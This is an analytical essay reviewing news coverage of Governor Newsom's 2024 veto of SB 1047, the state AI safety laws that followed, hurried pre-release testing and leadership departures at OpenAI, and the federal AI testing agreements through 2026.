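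### The governor's month

Newsom gave his first clear hint on 17 September at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) quoted him as saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." The law firm Covington & Burling later quoted him as worrying about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that he also spoke of "a deep sense of responsibility" to address more extreme concerns about AI.

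Three days later, Transformer called the remark "the strongest signal yet that he's planning to veto the bill". This was a good reading of an ambiguous speech, and Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers should have safety protocols, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. But he objected to SB 1047's criteria for which models to regulate.

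He first argued that the bill might give the public a "false sense of security", because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and "smaller, specialized models" might turn out to be just as dangerous. He had a point, because cost is only a rough guide to danger. A modest model trained on biological data might help someone design a pathogen more than a huge chatbot would. Regulators also could not have extended the bill to a cheap but dangerous model. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) explained that the state could revise the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million cost threshold would change only with inflation.

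However, that argument supports adding a law for small models and only weakly supports rejecting one for large models. After the veto, developers of either kind didn't have to meet the bill's duties. Newsom's argument is also hard to reconcile with his fear of a chilling effect, since rules for small models would apply to the startups and academics whom the bill's opponents said they were protecting.

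Newsom's second argument was that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was working in a high-risk setting, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model. Many AI rules do depend on how a system is used, with good reason, because software that screens job applicants can do more harm than software that checks spelling. But this approach suits harms that come from a product's intended use. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can turn to the same general-purpose model that others use to write emails, and the developer will not know in advance how each customer will use it.

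The critics of regulating AI by use have a much stronger argument than its supporters. Transformer noted briefly in its 4 October issue that this approach would "struggle to address the catastrophic risks 1047 was designed to prevent". In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi argued that if a state lets companies develop dangerous systems and then restricts their use, it cannot enforce the restrictions on users, "let alone on the systems themselves".

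Newsom's last complaint was that the bill was not based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He said experts were already doing this work at places including the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body for testing AI models. Amodei had mentioned the same institute in August but reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that California could pass a law and then use the institute's guidance. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener called the complaint "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while the bill could still be changed. If Newsom's office did stay silent until the end, that counts against the idea that he wanted a better version of SB 1047, though Wiener was not a neutral source.

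Alongside the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails", as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also reported. Transformer named the experts as Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Li had campaigned against the bill, and Hashim reported in the same item that Wiener had accused her of spreading false claims about it. But Hashim did not mention a16z's investment in Li's company, which he had thought important in August.

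### Whether Newsom meant what he wrote

Hashim wrote on 4 October that Newsom's argument about small models "makes no sense, and is very clearly not why he vetoed the bill". He then quoted reactions from people who disagreed about the bill itself, and three of those reactions help to test his claim.

Miles Brundage of OpenAI pointed out that the exemption for small models was meant as a proxy for exempting small companies. Newsom called the exemption a defect, yet Nancy Pelosi thanked him for protecting "small entrepreneurs and academia". Brundage concluded that California's Democrats were not trying very hard to show that they had acted on principle. His criticism of the party's case is sound, but Newsom's reasons can't be inferred from Pelosi's.

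Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, warned that Newsom now wanted a bill covering "*all* AI models, big and small", and that opponents would regret turning down a narrow one. Hammond took Newsom's message more literally than its wording required, because Newsom had asked the state to judge systems by their actual risks, which would not necessarily mean regulating every model.

Dean Ball thought the veto wise because the bill was "sweeping" and was "biting off more than it could chew", whereas Newsom's main complaint was that it left too much out. Ball's view shows that a reasonable person could favour the veto without being influenced by a donor, but it does not make Newsom's own argument any stronger.

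Hashim gave his own explanation for the veto in Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Several of his claims can be checked. He wrote that Google was a major donor to Representatives Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna and had lobbied against the bill. He also wrote that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist, and that Ron Conway, a large Democratic donor close to Pelosi and Newsom, owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Hashim hedged his account of Conway's part in the campaign, writing that Conway had "reportedly" lobbied against the bill and "seemingly" threatened Wiener's career.

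Hashim inferred from these ties that Newsom, with an eye on the presidency, "evidently" thought offending such people would do him too much political harm. He did not report anything Kinney or Conway had said to the governor, or give a figure for donations to him. The Google money went to members of Congress, who had no vote on a state bill. One of the companies Conway had invested in, Anthropic, did not oppose the bill and had told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Hashim did not mention other ties, such as the Los Angeles Times's report that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Such connections make it likely that Newsom often heard the industry's case from people he trusted, but they do not show that he disbelieved it.

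Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce suggest a simpler explanation. He said he wanted California to keep its lead in AI and feared that SB 1047 would endanger it. He began the argument in his veto message by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Governors ordinarily want to protect large local industries. Lobbying may well have strengthened that motive, but Hashim's evidence cannot show whether Newsom gave in to the industry or agreed with it.

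The editorial also made the bill sound milder than it was. Hashim wrote that SB 1047 would "have simply made these promises binding", meaning the companies' voluntary commitments to test their models, but the bill would also have required outside audits, a way to shut models down, and checks on cloud customers. He wrote that it had "sailed through the state legislature", though amendments had removed its new regulatory office and its perjury clause before it passed.

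### The laws that followed

Hashim called SB 1047 "the only viable path to AI regulation in the near term". This was wrong if the near term meant a year or more. On 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

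Hashim was closer to the truth in predicting that a more expansive bill had even less chance than SB 1047. SB 53, the lighter law that Newsom signed, does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, or create a duty to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. The New York and Illinois laws also rely mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's audits will begin two years later than SB 1047's would have.

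SB 53 is in some ways close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Companies write their own frameworks and must be honest about them, and they have 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had requested in place of 72 hours. But SB 53 omits what Anthropic called the core of its proposal, a developer's share of liability when a poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe.

The new law also weakens the argument in the veto message. Newsom rejected SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 also reserves most of its duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

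## OpenAI's departures and the federal testing agreements

No American law required AI companies to test their models for catastrophic risks in 2024, but many companies had promised to do so. In July 2023 leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Hashim wrote in an editorial on the veto that SB 1047 would have made these commitments binding. The companies promised to do safety research, reward outsiders who reported flaws (a "bug bounty"), and red-team their models before release (attack them to find out what harm they could do). Apple signed a year later, Transformer reported on 26 July 2024. Transformer reported several times that summer on whether the companies were keeping these promises, and most of this coverage was about OpenAI.

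### The commitments after a year

On 30 July, Transformer published *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, in which the journalist Lynette Bye examined the companies' record. The article's judgements came mainly from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies' safety work for AI Lab Watch, and Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group. Bye did not score the companies or go through the commitments one by one.

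The clearest failing was that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, a model's ability to make working copies of itself, even though the commitments named it as something to test for. Meta told Bye that it didn't test for self-replication specifically, but did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor.

The complaint about bug bounties was weaker. Bye wrote that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, although the commitments covered them. But she also called the commitments' wording vague, and Stein-Perlman told her that even a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies". Google, Microsoft and Meta also excluded important problems such as jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards), but Bye counted their programmes as technically meeting the commitment.

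Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically keeping most of their promises, but often weakly. So the headline is fair given the intent of the commitments, but rather harsh given their exact wording. Fergusson raised the more basic problem that outsiders could not tell how good the companies' red-teaming was, because companies did not publish the results or say exactly what they had tested for.

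In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues later did the systematic scoring that Bye had not attempted, applying a detailed rubric for the eight commitments to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. That may surprise readers of Transformer's coverage of the company, but such a rubric measures disclosure as well as conduct, so a company can earn credit for publishing tests that its own staff thought too hasty.

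The companies did worst on protecting their models' trained parameters, or weights, from theft, averaging 17%. Transformer reported that William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, had told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers at the company could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced systems.

### Hurried tests

On 12 July, Transformer summarised a Washington Post story, which the Sun Journal carried in full, about GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had released in May. GPT-4o was the first big trial of OpenAI's new procedure for catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and the testers compressed the evaluations into one week. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch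 party before knowing whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process".

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A member of the team that ran the tests said that a week had been enough, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. He also said that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI had planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

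Transformer reported that one employee denied negligence and that OpenAI had promised more time in future, but it left out the fallback plan. This omission was significant because the plan let OpenAI act on a bad result without missing its launch date. The plan did not remove the problem, though, since the advisers who reviewed the results also had little time to analyse them. Bye's report repeated the accusation two weeks later without any reply from OpenAI.

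Some evidence suggests that the tests missed something. On 27 September, Transformer cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had discovered only after launching GPT-4o that the model was more persuasive than the company's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's own account of the model, published in August, rated its persuasion risk as marginally "medium". If this was the same finding, it was probably not serious enough to have stopped the launch, since OpenAI released its o1 models in September with a medium rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

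METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, made a similar complaint about OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering. Transformer reported on 13 September that METR had less than a week to test the models and warned that its results "likely underestimate the model's capabilities". METR found that they did no better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

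That qualification takes away much of the reassurance. A model's performance as an agent depends on the software around it, and METR saw large gains from small improvements to that software. Many of the remaining failures also looked fixable. With more time, METR might have established whether o1 was considerably more capable than these results showed, as a pre-release test is supposed to do.

Transformer printed no reply from OpenAI about METR's deadline. The closest it came was a quote a week later from Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency who sat on OpenAI's safety committee, saying he was "heavily involved" in the oversight of o1. On 4 October, Transformer cited a Fortune report that OpenAI had rushed the release despite staff concerns about safety.

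Neither episode clearly broke the White House commitments, because a week of testing is enough to keep a promise to test a model before release. Five senators wrote to OpenAI in July asking how it would meet its public commitments on safety. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked whether the company had changed its safety review of new products, Transformer reported.

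### The people who left

Two prominent safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had already left OpenAI in May 2024. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on preventing existential risks from far more advanced AI. Leike wrote as he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then moved the team's work to other parts of the company.

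In July OpenAI replaced Aleksander Mądry as head of Preparedness, the team responsible for testing models for catastrophic risks. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said Mądry was moving to a "new and v important research project". Hashim wrote that it "sounds like he wasn't happy with the change", but gave no details. He also cited a report in The Information that gives better grounds for concern. Mądry had reported directly to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, but his successor had two managers between him and her.

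John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to "deepen" his focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, but that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI". Transformer quoted both statements, and the second distinguished his move from Leike's.

Altman left OpenAI's internal safety committee in September but remained chief executive. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who had joined the company's board the month before, was to chair the committee. Kolter was also a co-founder of Gray Swan, in which Dan Hendrycks had held a stake. Hashim wrote that the committee would "supposedly" become independent. His scepticism was reasonable, because a committee chaired by an OpenAI director is still part of OpenAI, though Altman's exit did remove an obvious conflict between launching products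 and judging their safety.

Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, a vice-president for research, left in the last week of September, the largest group to go. All three published friendly farewells. Hashim told readers, "We don't really know what's driven the departures." He noted that Murati had told Altman she was leaving only a few hours before the public announcement, then went through other outlets' reports. The Information blamed burnout and "turf wars", and said Altman had left difficult decisions to Murati. The Wall Street Journal described infighting and internal unrest over safety testing.

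Hashim raised a plan to end the non-profit's control of OpenAI as a more speculative explanation, and added that Altman denied any connection. This was careful reporting, but a few days later he wrote about the SB 1047 veto with far more certainty, even though his evidence of Newsom's motives was no more direct. The reports suggest that disputes over safety contributed to a bad atmosphere at OpenAI, but they don't establish that any of the three left because of those disputes.

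### The end of non-profit control

A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and a cap limited how much profit its investors could make. Both were meant to keep the company's mission ahead of its returns. On 6 September, Transformer first mentioned that OpenAI might change this structure as part of talks with investors. The following week it reported that Altman intended to remove the profit cap, and on 20 September it reported that he had told staff the structure would change in 2025. By the end of the month, Reuters had reported that the non-profit would keep a minority stake and lose control.

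The funding round closed in early October at $6.6 billion. Its terms reportedly would turn the investment into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. This gave the company a strong financial reason to convert, whatever its staff thought. Carroll Wainwright, a former employee, called Altman "a danger to OpenAI's non-profit mission".

Opposition to the conversion continued into June 2025, when a coalition of non-profits was preparing to meet a commission advising OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that a year later Joshua Achiam of OpenAI claimed the public already owned about 26% of the company through the OpenAI Foundation, and that his claim drew considerable disagreement. A stake of that size fits the Reuters report of a minority holding, but control of OpenAI depends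 on who can appoint and remove its directors.

### What the US AISI agreements provided

On 29 August 2024, the day the California Senate held its final vote on SB 1047, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a separate memorandum with each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would jointly research how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

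The announcement does not mention a power to block or delay a release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST also did not say how long before a release access would begin, and the timing of access had limited METR's work on o1. Still, the agreements improved on the White House commitments because they would let government scientists examine a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's description of its tests.

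Transformer was on its summer break at the time. On 6 September, Hashim gave the agreements one sentence in the "Policy" section, saying that the two companies would give the institute early access for testing. He did not mention that the arrangement was voluntary. This coverage was thin, given that the agreements bore directly on Bye's report, which had quoted Chris Painter of METR: "Eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth."

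The agreements led to a published report in December, in which US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their joint evaluation of a version of o1 before its release. The evaluation covered biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development.

The institute had a weak legal footing because it was created under President Biden's executive order on AI, which Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal. In September the House Science Committee advanced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorised the institute in law as the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The committee settled on $10 million in funding after some debate. Hashim called the bill a "stripped down" version of a Senate proposal, and reported that Anthropic had endorsed both.

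### Federal testing since 2024

The new administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Garrison Lovely pointed out that the announcement did not mention the risk of losing control of AI systems. Congress had still not authorised the centre in June 2026, when a draft House bill proposed to do so with $100 million a year. Hashim doubted that the bill would get far.

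That month President Trump signed an executive order on testing, which also relied on the companies' consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. Security agencies build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. If a model crosses the threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to selected "trusted partners". The National Security Agency's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

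OpenAI said it would comply with the order. It also proposed that CAISI be required to evaluate the most capable models, but have no power to "approve or block deployments". Testing would then be compulsory, but the company would still decide whether to release a model, as in 2024. In October the White House and several leading companies agreed on another voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

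The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre's independence is in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.
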